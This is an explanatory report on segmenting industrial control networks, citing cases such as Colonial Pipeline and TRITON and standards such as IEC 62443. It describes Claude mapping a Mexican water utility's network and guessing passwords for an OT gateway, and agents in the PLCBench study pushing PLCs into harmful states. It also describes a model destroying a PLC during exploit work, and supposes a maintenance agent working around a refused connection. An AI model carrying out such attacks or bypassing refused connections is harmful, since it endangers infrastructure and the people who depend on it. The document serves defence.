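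A DMZ that accepted the same stolen passwords would have offered little more protection. SANS and E-ISAC recommend requiring two-factor authentication for VPN users and dividing the directory, which would have made the stolen passwords less useful. They also advise companies to remove unneeded VPNs and route the rest through a dedicated DMZ, where staff can monitor the connections. Their analysis relies on public information, so it can't establish how much each missing measure mattered at each company.

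### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021, the company found ransomware on its office computers. It then shut down the pipeline and began restarting it on 12 May. The FBI and CISA said there was no indication that the attackers had moved into OT.

Joseph Blount, the chief executive at the time, told the US Senate in June that the company had stopped the pipeline to keep the attack from spreading to the control network. The attackers had come in through an old VPN account that needed only a password. Even if the IT/OT boundary held, the company wasn't sure enough of it to keep pumping fuel. Better separation might have helped, and so might a quick way to verify that it was working.

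CNN also reported, citing people briefed on the matter, that the attack had affected the billing system and that the company worried about how to charge customers for fuel. If so, the pipeline depended on an office system for business reasons, and even a perfect firewall would not have changed that. NCSC asks owners to consider, before they add a connection, whether an outage in a business system could shut down the physical process. A company also needs to be able to run the plant while it is disconnected from the office network.

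### The Monterrey water utility, 2026

In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area in Mexico. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT to process the collected data. The same campaign compromised 11 Mexican government organisations, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's files, and Dragos analysed more than 350 of them.

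Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an attacker who asked Claude to map an office network without mentioning industrial equipment. Claude found a server with an industrial gateway and a platform for monitoring and controlling equipment. The platform passed data between OT and IT, and office machines could open its login page. Claude identified the platform as a possible route to the plant and rated it a valuable target. It also worked out that logging in required a single password.

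Claude then read the vendor's documentation, compiled a list of default and utility-specific passwords, and ran an automated guessing attack. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports two rounds of guessing. Every guess failed, and the attacker moved on to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control system or even gained a view of the plant.

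The attacker didn't guess the password, but the network separation had already partly failed, because an ordinary office machine could open the gateway's login page. In the design described above, office staff would read a replica in the DMZ and have no connection to the gateway. A correct guess might have given the attacker anything from a few readings to control of equipment, depending on how the utility had set up the platform. The utility was also lucky that the attacker gave up after two rounds.

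Dragos reports that Claude identified the OT connection within hours of gaining access to the office network, in an intrusion whose human operator showed no real knowledge of industrial systems. This weakens the assumption that office intruders will leave a plant alone because they don't recognize its systems. But the attacker set the overall task, and Dragos says it has not seen attackers use AI that carries out whole attacks on industrial systems by itself. It also says that the techniques were well known and that the AI mainly made the work faster.

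Dragos concludes that prevention alone will become less effective and that companies need to monitor their OT networks. It sells a product for this. The advice is reasonable, but a preventive measure stopped this attack.

### The January 2026 principles

The international principles on OT connectivity came out on 15 January 2026 (ASD's ACSC, 2026). NCSC led the work with ASD's ACSC, which is the Australian government's cyber security centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, CISA, the FBI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and the national cyber security centres of the Netherlands and New Zealand. The right-hand column gives one or two of the main demands under each principle in NCSC's document.

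| Principle | What it asks of the owner |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Balance the risks and opportunities | Write a business case for every connection and make a senior person responsible for its risk |
| 2. Limit the exposure of connectivity | Open connections from inside OT, and only when someone needs them |
| 3. Centralise and standardise connections | Bring all vendors in by one well-guarded route instead of a separate one for each |
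| 4. Use standardised and secure protocols | Check that messages have the expected format and values |
| 5. Harden the OT boundary | Keep boundary equipment up to date and replace default passwords |
| 6. Limit the impact of compromise | Divide the plant's network and keep monitoring systems from issuing commands |
| 7. Log and monitor all connectivity | Learn what normal traffic looks like and investigate departures from it |
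| 8. Establish an isolation plan | Plan and rehearse how to disconnect the plant |

The agencies present the principles as goals rather than minimum requirements, and accept that an owner with little money may have to prioritize. They suggest setting priorities by how important each device is to the process, what backup systems exist, and how long a change would take. A small waterworks could begin by finding every cellular modem and every login page that outsiders or office machines can open. That would probably protect it more than installing an expensive diode on one of several links.

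The document is stricter about old equipment, telling owners to treat any product that no longer gets security updates as untrusted and to rely on segmentation only until they can replace it. Many plants will find this hard because PLCs stay in service for so long. NCSC also warns that if only one control separates a device from an outside network, the failure of that control gives an attacker immediate and complete access.

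## Dividing the control network into zones

If a plant's only internal boundary is the industrial DMZ, an intruder who gets through it can reach every HMI and PLC. The usual method for dividing the control network further comes from Part 3-2 of ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards that ISA develops with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISA (2020) warns that there is "no simple recipe", because plants face different threats and their owners tolerate different amounts of risk. The standard therefore sets out a sequence of steps that owners follow to decide on their own zones.

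The map consists of zones and conduits. A zone is a group of machines with the same security requirements. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connect two or more zones and have the same security requirements.

### From an inventory to a map

The owner first chooses the system to study and lists every machine in it and every point where a connection can enter. For the invented plant with 235 machines, the list would start with the 30 in OT. It should also include cellular modems, contractors' laptops, and cables missing from firewall diagrams. *How to Define Zones and Conduits*, a post by the consultant Maximillian Kon for ISA's cybersecurity alliance (ISAGCA), counts even a serial cable between two computers as a conduit. Kon adds that one PLC can easily connect to ten or more.

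The next step is a rough estimate of the worst that could happen if an intruder controlled the system, which must come before the zones are drawn because the grouping depends on it. Suppose cell A of the plant heats a flammable solvent and cell D wraps pallets. Both cells have five PLCs of the same model, but a bad command could start a fire in cell A and would only spoil some packaging in cell D.

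The owner then groups the machines by function and consequence, and sometimes by location or by who is responsible for them. The only separation Part 3-2 requires is between business and control equipment, but it recommends separate zones for safety equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices, and devices that connect over outside networks. If the owner can't separate the safety equipment, the whole zone containing it counts as a safety zone, so the ordinary PLCs there must also meet the stricter requirements.

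With a historian added, the example plant might have seven zones: the four cells with their HMIs, the process engineering workstation, the historian and the safety equipment. The engineering workstation and the historian each need five conduits, one to each cell and one to the DMZ. The cells need no conduits to each other, and the safety zone needs none.

If the rough estimate exceeds the risk the owner will tolerate, the owner studies each zone and conduit in detail. This means listing threats and weaknesses, estimating how likely and how harmful each threat is, and setting a target security level. The owner then accounts for existing protections and checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the owner can add protection or move machines to another zone. Kon complains that many people stop after the first grouping and skip the detailed study.

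The last steps are to write down the requirements and have the manager responsible for the process approve them. The specialists who do the study usually have no authority to accept a risk on the company's behalf.

### Security levels and the attackers they assume

A target security level describes the attacker that a zone should withstand. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems* gives the standard's definitions, and Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* matches each level to a type of attacker.

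| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation | Typical attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Casual or coincidental violation | – | – | – | Someone who makes a mistake |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low | A lone hacker or criminal |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate | A group of hacktivists or terrorists |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High | A state |

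The same scale also measures what a product can do (its capability level) and what the finished plant does in practice (its achieved level). If an old PLC falls short of its zone's target, IEC allows the owner to make up the difference with other measures, such as a filtering device in front of the PLC.

A level can also be a list of seven numbers, one for each kind of requirement. One of IEC's examples is (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3). The fourth number is for data confidentiality, and the fifth is for restricting data flow, which includes segmentation.

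For a single component, such as a PLC, the standard has 50 requirements at level 1, 93 at level 2, 116 at level 3 and 122 at level 4, according to ISASecure's *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024). The largest increase is from level 1 to level 2. At level 1, everyone with the same role may share an account, and a PLC doesn't have to check the identity of other software, so it may be unable to distinguish an AI agent's commands from the HMI's. Level 2 requires the PLC to identify each person, program and device, and to limit what each may do.

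ISASecure recommends level 2 as the minimum for off-the-shelf components. This seems justified because level 1 does not cover intentional attacks, although ISASecure runs a certification programme for such products and so benefits from stricter requirements.

### When specialist skill becomes cheap

In the table, skill rises along with resources and motivation. This is a reasonable assumption about people, because learning to attack a control system takes time and few would do it without money or a cause. But an AI agent can supply the skill to someone who has neither money nor a cause.

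*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, US Department of Energy and EPA, 2026) describes attackers who use AI to write scripts against a widely used family of controllers. The agencies say this greatly reduces the expertise and time needed. Their evidence concerns reconnaissance and tool testing, and they don't say how many controllers the attackers got into.

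A lone criminal with an agent may thus have the low resources and low motivation of level 2 but the specialist skills of level 3. The owner could raise every level 2 zone to level 3, but that would add 23 requirements per component, and many old PLCs can't meet even level 2.

Checking why each zone got its level would be better. If the owner chose level 2 for cell A because few attackers understand solvent heating, that reason is now weaker and the target should probably be level 3. If the owner chose level 2 for cell D because spoiled packaging costs little, attackers' easier access to expertise makes less difference.

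A company's own agent that exceeds its task fits the scale even less well. It intends no harm, so its actions resemble the coincidental violations that level 1 covers. But Schneider Electric describes the level 1 offender as having no attack skills, and a maintenance agent that looks for a way around a refused connection may have many. Level 1 is therefore too low for any zone that such an agent can reach.

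### Which machines may read, write and program

Zones and conduits determine which machines can connect. The owner must also decide what may pass over each connection. A read fetches a value from a controller, such as a temperature. A write changes a value, such as a set point. A program download replaces the instructions that the controller follows.

The table below gives rules for the example plant. They change the earlier design with internal divisions in two ways. A historian now collects data from the PLCs, so the HMIs no longer need a connection to the DMZ. One of the two engineering workstations now works only with the safety controllers, and staff have to use it in person because the jump host can't connect to it.

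| Machine that opens the connection | Machine that accepts it | Read | Write | Program download |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering workstation | Any PLC | Yes | During booked work | During booked work |
| HMI | PLCs in its own cell | Yes | Set points and operator commands | No |
| PLC | PLCs in its own cell | Yes | No | No |
| Historian | Any PLC | Yes | No | No |
| Safety workstation | Safety controllers | Yes | During booked work | During booked work |
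| Any other of these machines | Any other | No | No | No |

Engineers need all three permissions because they read values to find a fault, write values to test a repair and download programs to change how the PLC works. Write and download permission can expire when the booked work ends, because nobody should be reprogramming a PLC at other times. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA advise owners to let only approved engineering workstations program Siemens PLCs, and to look for connections from any other machine and for writes outside planned changes.

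An operator has to see and adjust the process, so the HMI can read and write. It doesn't need to replace programs. It also doesn't need to connect to other cells, because the operator who watches the solvent doesn't run the pallet wrapper. Blocking both means that an intruder on the HMI in cell D can disrupt the wrapping but can't touch the heater.

PLCs in the same cell often depend on each other. For example, the one that runs a pump may need the tank level from its neighbour. It can read that level and use its own program to control the pump. If the PLCs could also write to each other, an intruder who controlled one could send commands to the other four.

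The historian only keeps records, so it only needs to read from the PLCs. But it connects to all 20 of them, and a firewall that checks only addresses would also let it write to them. An intruder on the historian could then change values anywhere in the plant. The connection in this row of the table therefore needs either equipment that can distinguish reads from writes or a one-way gateway, which the five agencies recommend for historians where it suits the plant.

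The last row blocks some connections that would be convenient. HMIs could show longer trends if they could query the historian, but an intruder in one cell might then be able to reach the other three through it. Engineers who want old readings can instead use the replica in the DMZ from an office laptop. A connection from the engineering workstation to the HMIs would let staff load new screens, but they seldom need to do this and can use checked removable media during an outage.

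Under the earlier design, an intruder who started in the office and took over the jump host could eventually reach 24 OT machines. Under these rules, the same intruder could reach 21 (the engineering workstation and the 20 PLCs) and could no longer reach either safety controller.

All 20 PLCs on that route are reachable only through the engineering workstation, so it needs the tightest zone in the plant. According to the five agencies, the attackers who target Siemens PLCs disguise their scripts as monitoring tools. Such a script would fail on an office computer because of where the connection came from, but on the engineering workstation it would satisfy every rule in the table during booked work. The owner therefore has to control what runs on that computer as well as what connects to it. The agencies recommend an allowlist, which lets only approved programs start. The workstation also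 should not be used for email or web browsing.

### TRITON and the safety controllers

A serious accident in a well-protected process usually requires the process to become dangerous and the safety system to fail. An intruder who can reach both the control and safety systems from one foothold may be able to cause both failures.

In 2017, attackers broke into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East with malware called TRITON. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian research institute. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?*, which quotes the security company FireEye, reports that the attackers gained remote access to the safety system's engineering workstation and tried to reprogram the controllers. One controller went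 into a fail-safe state and shut the process down, which led the owner to investigate and find the intrusion. If the new program had loaded without error, the plant might have kept running with a safety system that the attackers controlled.

The attackers reached the safety system through its connection to the ordinary control system. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* cites a Dragos report that this connection went against best practice. Someone had also left the key on the front of the safety controller in the "program" position. In the "run" position, the controller would not have accepted a new program. Separating the two networks or turning the key to "run" might have stopped the attack.

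Google Cloud reports that the group behind TRITON was in its target's networks for almost a year before it reached the safety workstation, and that it concentrated on getting into OT after gaining a foothold in the office network. The existing boundaries may have slowed the group down, but it also took care to avoid detection, so we can't tell from this case how long a faster, noisier intruder would have needed.

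FireEye and Nozomi Networks, which sells security products for industrial networks, concluded that owners should put the safety system on its own network, keep its engineering workstation off every other network, and lock the key so that nobody can load a program. The example plant's earlier design broke the second rule because one workstation could connect to both the PLCs and the safety controllers. The key is a particularly good defence against AI agents because software can't turn it, but someone has to turn it back after each job.

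Operators still need to know when the safety system has acted. The safety controllers in the example plant could signal this to the PLCs over wires that carry a voltage but no messages. A plant that wants more detail could use a one-way gateway, which the FBI also recommended, according to Dark Reading's *Triton Malware Still Targeting Energy Firms*. The FBI warned that attackers could design a similar attack on other makes of safety system. The Siemens models that attackers were targeting in August 2026 include safety controllers.

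The boundary must not create a new danger. The standard requires safety functions to keep working if a firewall fails and cuts off their zone, or if a flood of traffic blocks the network. The safety controllers in the example plant therefore need their own sensors and shutdown valves, and they can't rely on readings from a PLC.

### What agents do with a PLC they can reach

PLCBench (Zhou et al., August 2026) tested AI agents on real PLCs. It ran every combination of five models, four PLCs and four simulated processes three times, for 240 runs. In each run, the agent had up to 100 actions and one hour. To succeed, it had to keep the process in a specified harmful state, such as a tank more than 85% full, for 30 continuous seconds.

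| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
| --- | --- |
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the PLC | 142 |
| Changed a value linked to the process | 137 |
| Kept the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Sustained the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

In 98 runs, the agent never made a valid read. In 62 others, it changed a process-linked value but couldn't sustain the objective. In the remaining 5, it made a valid read but never changed a process-linked value.

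The test rules excluded program downloads, so a ban on downloads would not have prevented any of the 75 successes. The agents did all their damage by reading and writing values while the PLC ran its normal program, which is roughly what the table above allows an HMI to do in its own cell. An agent that controls an HMI may therefore be able to cause physical harm in that cell, and the zone boundary is there to protect the other three cells.

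Success rates varied widely between models. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs (79%), while each of the other four succeeded in between 5 and 15. Attackers can choose their model, so a plant owner should pay more attention to the 79% than to the overall 31%.

The type of PLC also mattered. The agents read valid data in all 60 runs on the Siemens PLC and in 58 on the Schneider one, but in only 12 each on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi PLCs, whose protocols gave them more trouble. Zhou and colleagues describe the unfamiliar protocols as an obstacle that owners shouldn't count on. GPT 5.5 still succeeded in 15 of its 24 runs on those two PLCs, and when the researchers replaced the real PLCs with a software version that used a common protocol, the agents changed a process-linked value in all 60 runs.

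In many successful runs, the agents exploited a gap in the PLC's protective logic. In the single-tank process, the harmful state began at 85% full, but the PLC did not force the tank to drain until 90%. The agents sustained the harmful state in 25 of the 34 runs in which they changed a process-linked value. In the heating process, the harmful state began at 130°C and the automatic trip at 135°C, and the agents succeeded in 20 of 36 such runs. Zhou and colleagues recommend independent safety mechanisms that don't depend on values an intruder can change through the same PLC, which is another reason to use separate safety controllers.

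### Process data and write access

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether better information helped the agents. They repeated 90 of the runs on the Siemens and Schneider PLCs, covering three of the processes, with a more detailed view of the process that included intermediate measurements, the state of the control loop and summaries of recent behaviour. The extra detail made no difference to whether the agents read valid data, which they did in all 90 runs under both conditions.

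Once the agents had changed a process-linked value, they sustained the harmful state more often with the detailed view (57 of 89 runs, or 64.0%) than with the basic view (38 of 86, or 44.2%).

This supports rules that keep detailed data and write access on separate machines where the work allows it. In the example plant, the historian can read all the data but can't change anything. The HMI needs both kinds of access, because an operator has to see the process to control it. Taking detail off the operator's screen would also make an attack harder to notice. The most the owner can do is limit the HMI's data and commands to one cell.

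The result also casts some doubt on security targets that treat confidentiality as unimportant, such as IEC's example, which sets it at 1 and most other requirements at 3. An intruder could study a year of process records on the office network and use them later from an engineering workstation. But even with the basic view, the agents succeeded 44.2% of the time after a relevant write, so an owner who has to choose should restrict write access before hiding data.

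PLCBench did not test segmentation, because every run started with a PLC that the agent could already reach. The runs also had no operators to intervene and no defences of the kind Zhou and colleagues recommend. The results show what may happen if a boundary fails or the intruder starts inside the cell, but they can't show how often an agent would get through a boundary.

### An exploit for a WAGO controller

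PLCBench's agents used the PLCs' normal interfaces. In a harder experiment, published in September 2026, researchers at Forescout started with an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, for one model of PLC made by the German company WAGO. They used Claude to adapt it to a similar model with the same flaw, so that the PLC would run code of their choosing without a password.

It worked, but only with a lot of help. One early session produced an invalid exploit, and later ones followed false leads until they reached the limit on how much text the model could handle. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, which could handle more, showed it where the flaw was and helped it analyse the PLC's software. The final stage cost $535.74 in model fees and took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days. The cost excludes the earlier stages and the researchers' pay.

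Once the exploit worked, Claude wrote two more versions within 12 minutes that each made the PLC send messages over the network. The researchers then asked for a program to control the PLC remotely. During the tests, Claude's code overwrote part of the PLC's permanent memory and destroyed the device.

Forescout accepts that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and still had a working PLC at the end. The experiment is evidence against assuming that AI makes all level 3 skills easy to acquire. Agents in PLCBench learned to use unfamiliar PLCs on their own, but this exploit needed an expert throughout. That could change quickly with models that Forescout names as stronger than the one it used, including Anthropic's Mythos.

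The exploit required a connection to the PLC's file-transfer service. None of the work in the permitted-traffic table needs that service, so the owner can switch it off or block it at the edge of the cell. Blocking it at the edge would not stop an intruder already on a machine inside the cell, unless the owner also filtered traffic within the cell. An intruder who exploited the PLC could then use it to attack neighbouring devices. In earlier research, Forescout used the same flaw in a scenario in which an attacker overrode the safety system of a movable bridge.

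The destroyed PLC may be the more relevant result for most plants, because Claude was doing what the researchers had asked. Forescout sees a more immediate risk in an authorised agent taking a wrong action than in an agent deciding to attack a controller. A company that wants an agent to write or test PLC code should give it a spare PLC in a separate zone, with no conduit to the running cells.

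## Enforcing the divisions on equipment that is hard to change

A list of permitted connections has no effect until a device enforces it. Many PLCs can't, so the owner has to choose other equipment to do it.

### Five methods of enforcement

| Method | Where it sits | What it inspects | What it misses | What happens when it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLANs with access lists | Switches and routers | Addresses and the service requested | Traffic inside a VLAN, contents of messages | A wrong setting can open a path without anyone noticing |
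| Firewall in front of a cell | On the cable into the cell | Addresses, service, state of the connection | Traffic inside the cell, contents of messages | It cuts the cell off, or passes everything if it has a bypass |
| Control of each switch port | Every port, including those inside a cell | Which device is plugged in and which others it contacts | Contents of messages | Machines on that switch lose contact with each other |
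| Software on the host | HMIs, workstations, servers | The program and user behind a connection | Machines that can't run it | An intruder with administrator rights can turn it off |
| Industrial protocol filter | In a firewall, or a small box in front of one PLC | The command, the data it affects, sometimes the value | Encrypted or unknown protocols | As for a firewall, and it may misread a valid command |

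VLANs are usually the cheapest method because many plants already own switches that support them. For critical equipment such as safety controllers, Stouffer and colleagues suggest physically separate switches. A typing mistake in a VLAN setting then could not connect the safety controllers to the rest of the plant, because someone would have to plug in a cable to do that.

If a firewall in front of a cell breaks down or loses power, the cell can lose contact with the rest of the plant. Some models have a bypass that joins the two cables when the power fails, so traffic continues unfiltered. The owner has to choose between lost contact and unfiltered traffic for each cell, and the choice is easier if the cell can run by itself. In its April 2026 guidance on OT, CISA advises owners to design each segment to depend as little as possible on outside networks.

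For example, suppose the level sensor in the town's water tower sends its readings to the pump's PLC over the network. A firewall between the tower and the pump would interrupt the control loop whenever it failed. If the firewall were placed around both instead, the loop would keep running when it failed, and the operator would lose only the view from the control room. Stouffer and colleagues warn that lost communication can also trigger a fail-safe shutdown, so owners should define in advance how much loss the equipment can tolerate.

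Traffic between two PLCs in the same cell never passes through a firewall at the cell's edge, but switches that control each port can restrict it. The 802.1X standard makes a device prove its identity before the switch gives it access, but many PLCs don't support it. SANS teaches an alternative that identifies a device by its type, role, location and pattern of communication. This method suits old equipment better, but it is weaker proof of identity because another machine may be able to imitate those traits.

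Host software can tell which program opened a connection. On the engineering workstation, it could let the vendor's programming tool contact a PLC and block a script that an AI agent had just written on the same computer. A firewall would treat the two alike. However, CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025) warns that such software needs installing on every machine and may not work with OT or old equipment. (The guidance calls this software an "agent", which has nothing to do with AI agents.)

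### Letting a read through and blocking a write

Modbus, a 1979 protocol that many makes of PLC still use, illustrates what a protocol filter adds. Each request contains a function code, a number for the action the PLC should take. Code 3 reads values stored in numbered registers, and code 6 writes a value to one register. Suppose register 40 of the waterworks' PLC holds the tower's set point in centimetres, so a set point of eight metres is stored as 800.

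| Part of the message | A read | A write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function code | 3 | 6 |
| Register | 40 | 40 |
| Last number | 1 (how many registers to read) | 950 (the new value) |

Both messages go to the same PLC and the same service, so a firewall that checks only addresses and services has to pass both or block both. A protocol filter first checks that the sender may contact the PLC, then checks that the function code inside the message is one the sender may use. If the historian may use only code 3, the filter passes its reads but drops the write that an intruder on the historian sends, and the set point stays at 800.

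The HMI is harder to restrict because the operator has to be able to change the set point. If the filter can check values, the owner could let the HMI use code 6 only on register 40 and only for values from 600 to 850. The filter would then block the message in the table even if it came from the HMI. An AI agent that controlled the HMI could still lower the water in the tower to six metres, which would reduce the town's reserve, but it couldn't use this register to make the tower overflow. CISA lists read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC among the uses of microsegmentation in OT.

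The rule should name the codes that each sender may use, rather than ban code 6, because Modbus has several other codes for writing.

If a message is still encrypted when it reaches the filter, the filter can check its network addresses but not its function code. Where owners need encryption, CISA's 2026 guidance advises them to concentrate on encrypting the parts of a message that reveal what someone is doing, such as register addresses and function codes, which are the parts the filter has to read.

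One solution is to have a gateway decrypt the traffic shortly before it reaches the PLC and to place the filter between the gateway and the PLC. Alternatively, the sender can sign messages without encrypting them, so that the receiver can check them and the filter can still read the command. CISA considers signing generally safer than full encryption in OT, partly because an expired certificate need not stop the plant if the messages remain readable.

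Proprietary protocols cause a similar problem, because a filter can interpret only the formats its maker has programmed into it. Some PLC makers send program downloads inside Modbus messages, using their own function code, whose contents they don't publish. The owner can block that code except when it comes from the engineering workstation during scheduled work, but the filter can't distinguish a good program from a bad one. An obscure protocol may therefore hinder the owner's filter for longer than it hinders an AI agent like those in PLCBench.

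### The key on the front of the controller

Some ordinary PLCs also have a key switch like the one in the TRITON attack. The switch can block a program download even if every firewall on the way would allow it. Stouffer and colleagues recommend leaving the key in "run" except while someone is programming the PLC, and keeping equipment cabinets locked.

Many models have a third position, "remote", in which software can switch the PLC between "run" and "program". This helps an engineer who looks after pumps in several towns, but it removes most of the protection.

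The key usually doesn't block changes to set points, since operators make them while the plant is running, so it would have done little against the agents in PLCBench. It is still worth using because a filter may have to allow downloads from the engineering workstation, and the key protects against an intruder there. The filter's limits on values cover the risk from changes to set points.

### Introducing the rules on a running plant

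CISA's 2025 guidance divides the work into four phases: choose what to segment, find out what it depends on, decide on the rules, and deploy them. The owner repeats these phases for one part of the network at a time. The guidance draws mainly on federal agencies' experience, has only a short section on OT, and mentions a planned technical guide. The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance's *Zero Trust Microsegmentation Guidance* (2026) covers office and industrial networks together.

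NIST is also updating SP 800-82, the guide by Stouffer and colleagues, whose third revision came out in September 2023. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened work on a fourth revision in January and proposed expanding the advice on AI, cloud services and zero trust, the principle that a machine's location on a network should not by itself give it access.

CISA suggests that an owner might start with whatever is easiest and move on to critical equipment after gaining experience. In the example plant, the owner would start with cell D, where a mistake would spoil some pallet wrapping, and leave the solvent heater in cell A until later.

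Staff first record the cell's traffic for 30 days by connecting a recorder to a tap on the cable or to a mirror port, which sends out a copy of everything that passes through the switch. The recorder sends nothing onto the network, so it is safe for old devices. Staff then have a list of which machines connected, how often and with which commands.

They then draft the rules by comparing this record with the permitted-traffic table. Suppose the record shows that a PLC in cell D fetches label data from an office server every morning, which no row of the table allows. Staff could add a row and record the reason, but that would let the PLC connect directly to the office. Moving the label data to a server in the DMZ would be better. CISA wants the people who use a system to take part in these decisions, because they know what the work requires.

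Next, staff install the firewall in alert-only mode. It passes all traffic and logs whatever the draft rules would have blocked. Installing it means unplugging a cable, so this step may need a short outage. One organisation that CISA describes used this mode to refine its rules before enforcing them, and asked a pilot group of users to check that everything still worked. An alert may mean that a rule is missing, a machine has the wrong settings or an intruder is present. Alert-only mode doesn't stop an AI agent from crossing the boundary, so the owner should set a date for ending it.

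Staff switch on enforcement during a planned shutdown. According to CISA's 2026 guidance, engineers, safety specialists, and operations and maintenance staff need to review a change like this, and full backups are needed immediately before and after it. The 2025 guidance advises owners to consider a way to undo new rules. In this plant, staff could return the firewall to alert-only mode, and they should practise this before production restarts.

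The last step is to test the rules from inside each zone, because an AI agent might start on an HMI or a contractor's laptop. A test from the office would check only the outermost boundary. The example plant has seven OT zones, so there are 42 possible directions of connection between zones (7 × 6). The rules allow only eight, from the engineering workstation and the historian to each of the four cells. A test laptop should fail to connect in the other 34. Any write command it sends in the historian's place should also fail.

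These tests open connections to old equipment, so staff should run them during the shutdown and try specific connections instead of scanning everything. Staff also need to confirm that the permitted connections work, because a firewall that blocked all traffic would pass any test that only checks whether forbidden connections fail.

### Traffic that appears only in rare events

A month's record can miss a connection that the plant badly needs. Suppose an emergency stop in the solvent cell sends one message to a PLC in the wrapping cell to halt the conveyor between them. If nobody listed this message when drawing the zones, and no emergency stop happened during the recording, the new rules would block it. Staff might not find out until the conveyor kept running during an emergency.

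If an event happens at random r times a year on average, the chance that a record of T years misses it is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. A 30-day record therefore has about a 92% chance (e^(−30/365)) of missing an event that happens once a year on average.

| Average frequency of the event | Missed by a 30-day record | Missed by a 90-day record | Missed by a one-year record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
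| Once a month | 37% | 5% | Less than 0.01% |
| Once a year | 92% | 78% | 37% |
| Once in ten years | 99% | 98% | 90% |

A longer record helps capture monthly events and is certain to include yearly maintenance if that follows a schedule. It does little for serious emergencies, which should be rare. CISA similarly says that software that detects intruders by learning a plant's normal traffic needs a learning period that covers all the plant's operating modes. Engineers may also need to add rules by hand for failures, such as a rule for the command that switches control to another controller.

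Engineers can find many of these connections in the plant's documents. A cause-and-effect matrix, for example, lists what each alarm or trip should set off. Engineers can also trigger some of the events during a shutdown, with the firewall still in alert-only mode. Useful tests include an emergency stop, a switch to a backup controller, a return of power after an outage and a restore from backup. If a message matters for safety, a dedicated wire is better than a firewall rule because it will still work if the firewall fails.

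### How rules decay

Even if the rules are correct on the first day, people tend to loosen them. Dragos' *Improving ICS/OT Security Perimeters with Network Segmentation* explains that users complain at once when an application stops working, but nobody complains when an application can reach something it shouldn't, and its users may not even know.

Temporary exceptions are one result. Suppose that, during a repair, an engineer lets an HMI in cell D open connections to the engineering workstation to fetch a file, then forgets to remove the rule. Before the change, an intruder on that HMI could reach the 5 PLCs in its cell. With the rule in place, an intruder who could take over the workstation could reach 21 OT machines, the workstation and all 20 PLCs. Staff would notice no difference, but an AI agent that tried each address in turn could find the opening. Each exception should therefore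 have an expiry date, after which the firewall removes it automatically.

Over-broad rules are another problem. It is quicker to allow the historian to use any service on a block of 256 addresses than to list 20 PLCs and the one service it needs. The historian then gets access to file transfer and maintenance services it doesn't need, and to any machine someone later adds to that block.

Modems that bypass the firewall are harder to find because they don't appear in its rules or logs. Staff have to open the cabinets and look, and can also check mobile phone bills for lines that nobody recognises. The water attacks of July 2026 suggest that this search may matter more to a small utility than a detailed review of its firewall rules.

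The firewall itself can also have flaws. In the simulated water plant described earlier, a flaw in the front firewall exposed the DMZ. CISA advises owners to patch edge devices and remote access systems more often than other OT equipment, because they often enforce the segmentation. Frequent patching may be difficult when a cell has a single firewall in front of it, because restarting the firewall cuts the cell off. CISA also notes that owners may need to manage segmentation over a network separate from the one that runs the plant. This would keep an intruder in a cell from reaching the firewall's settings page.

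Owners can find old rules by checking which ones the firewall has not used for a year, but they shouldn't delete those rules automatically. An unused rule might be a forgotten exception, or it might be the rule that lets the emergency stop signal through. The firewall's counter reads zero for both, so staff need a written reason for each rule. CISA recommends reviewing the segmentation periodically and updating its rules as part of the process for installing new equipment.

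### Uptime and cost

Plant managers can reasonably object that tight segmentation threatens the uptime it should protect. If a firewall works 99.99% of the time, it is down for about 53 minutes a year. With a backup that fails independently, both would be down at once for less than a second a year. But a backup wouldn't help with a wrong rule, because both firewalls would apply it. CISA describes OT's tolerance for disruption as extremely low, and warns that aggressive segmentation during an incident can stop production or cause a safety incident.

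This is a stronger argument against filters inside a cell than against a boundary around it. A message blocked inside the cell can break a control loop within milliseconds, but if the boundary blocks a message, a well-designed cell can keep running while staff fix the rule. Segmentation can also improve uptime, because a faulty device that floods its network with messages will disrupt one cell instead of the whole plant. CISA points out that OT networks have long used segmentation for reliability as well as security.

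Cost is a more difficult problem for small utilities, and upkeep may be a bigger obstacle than the purchase price. CISA acknowledges that small segments restrict lateral movement more but are harder to create and maintain, while large ones are easier to manage but need more monitoring. Every new sensor or pump can require a rule change by someone who understands both the firewall and the process, and a waterworks with two employees may have nobody who does. If the staff respond to each problem by allowing more traffic, an elaborate design will soon protect the utility less than a simple one they understand.

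NIST's *Security Segmentation Small Manufacturing* (2023) presents segmentation as cost-effective for small manufacturers. Its intended readers include company owners and operations managers, since these firms may have no network specialist.

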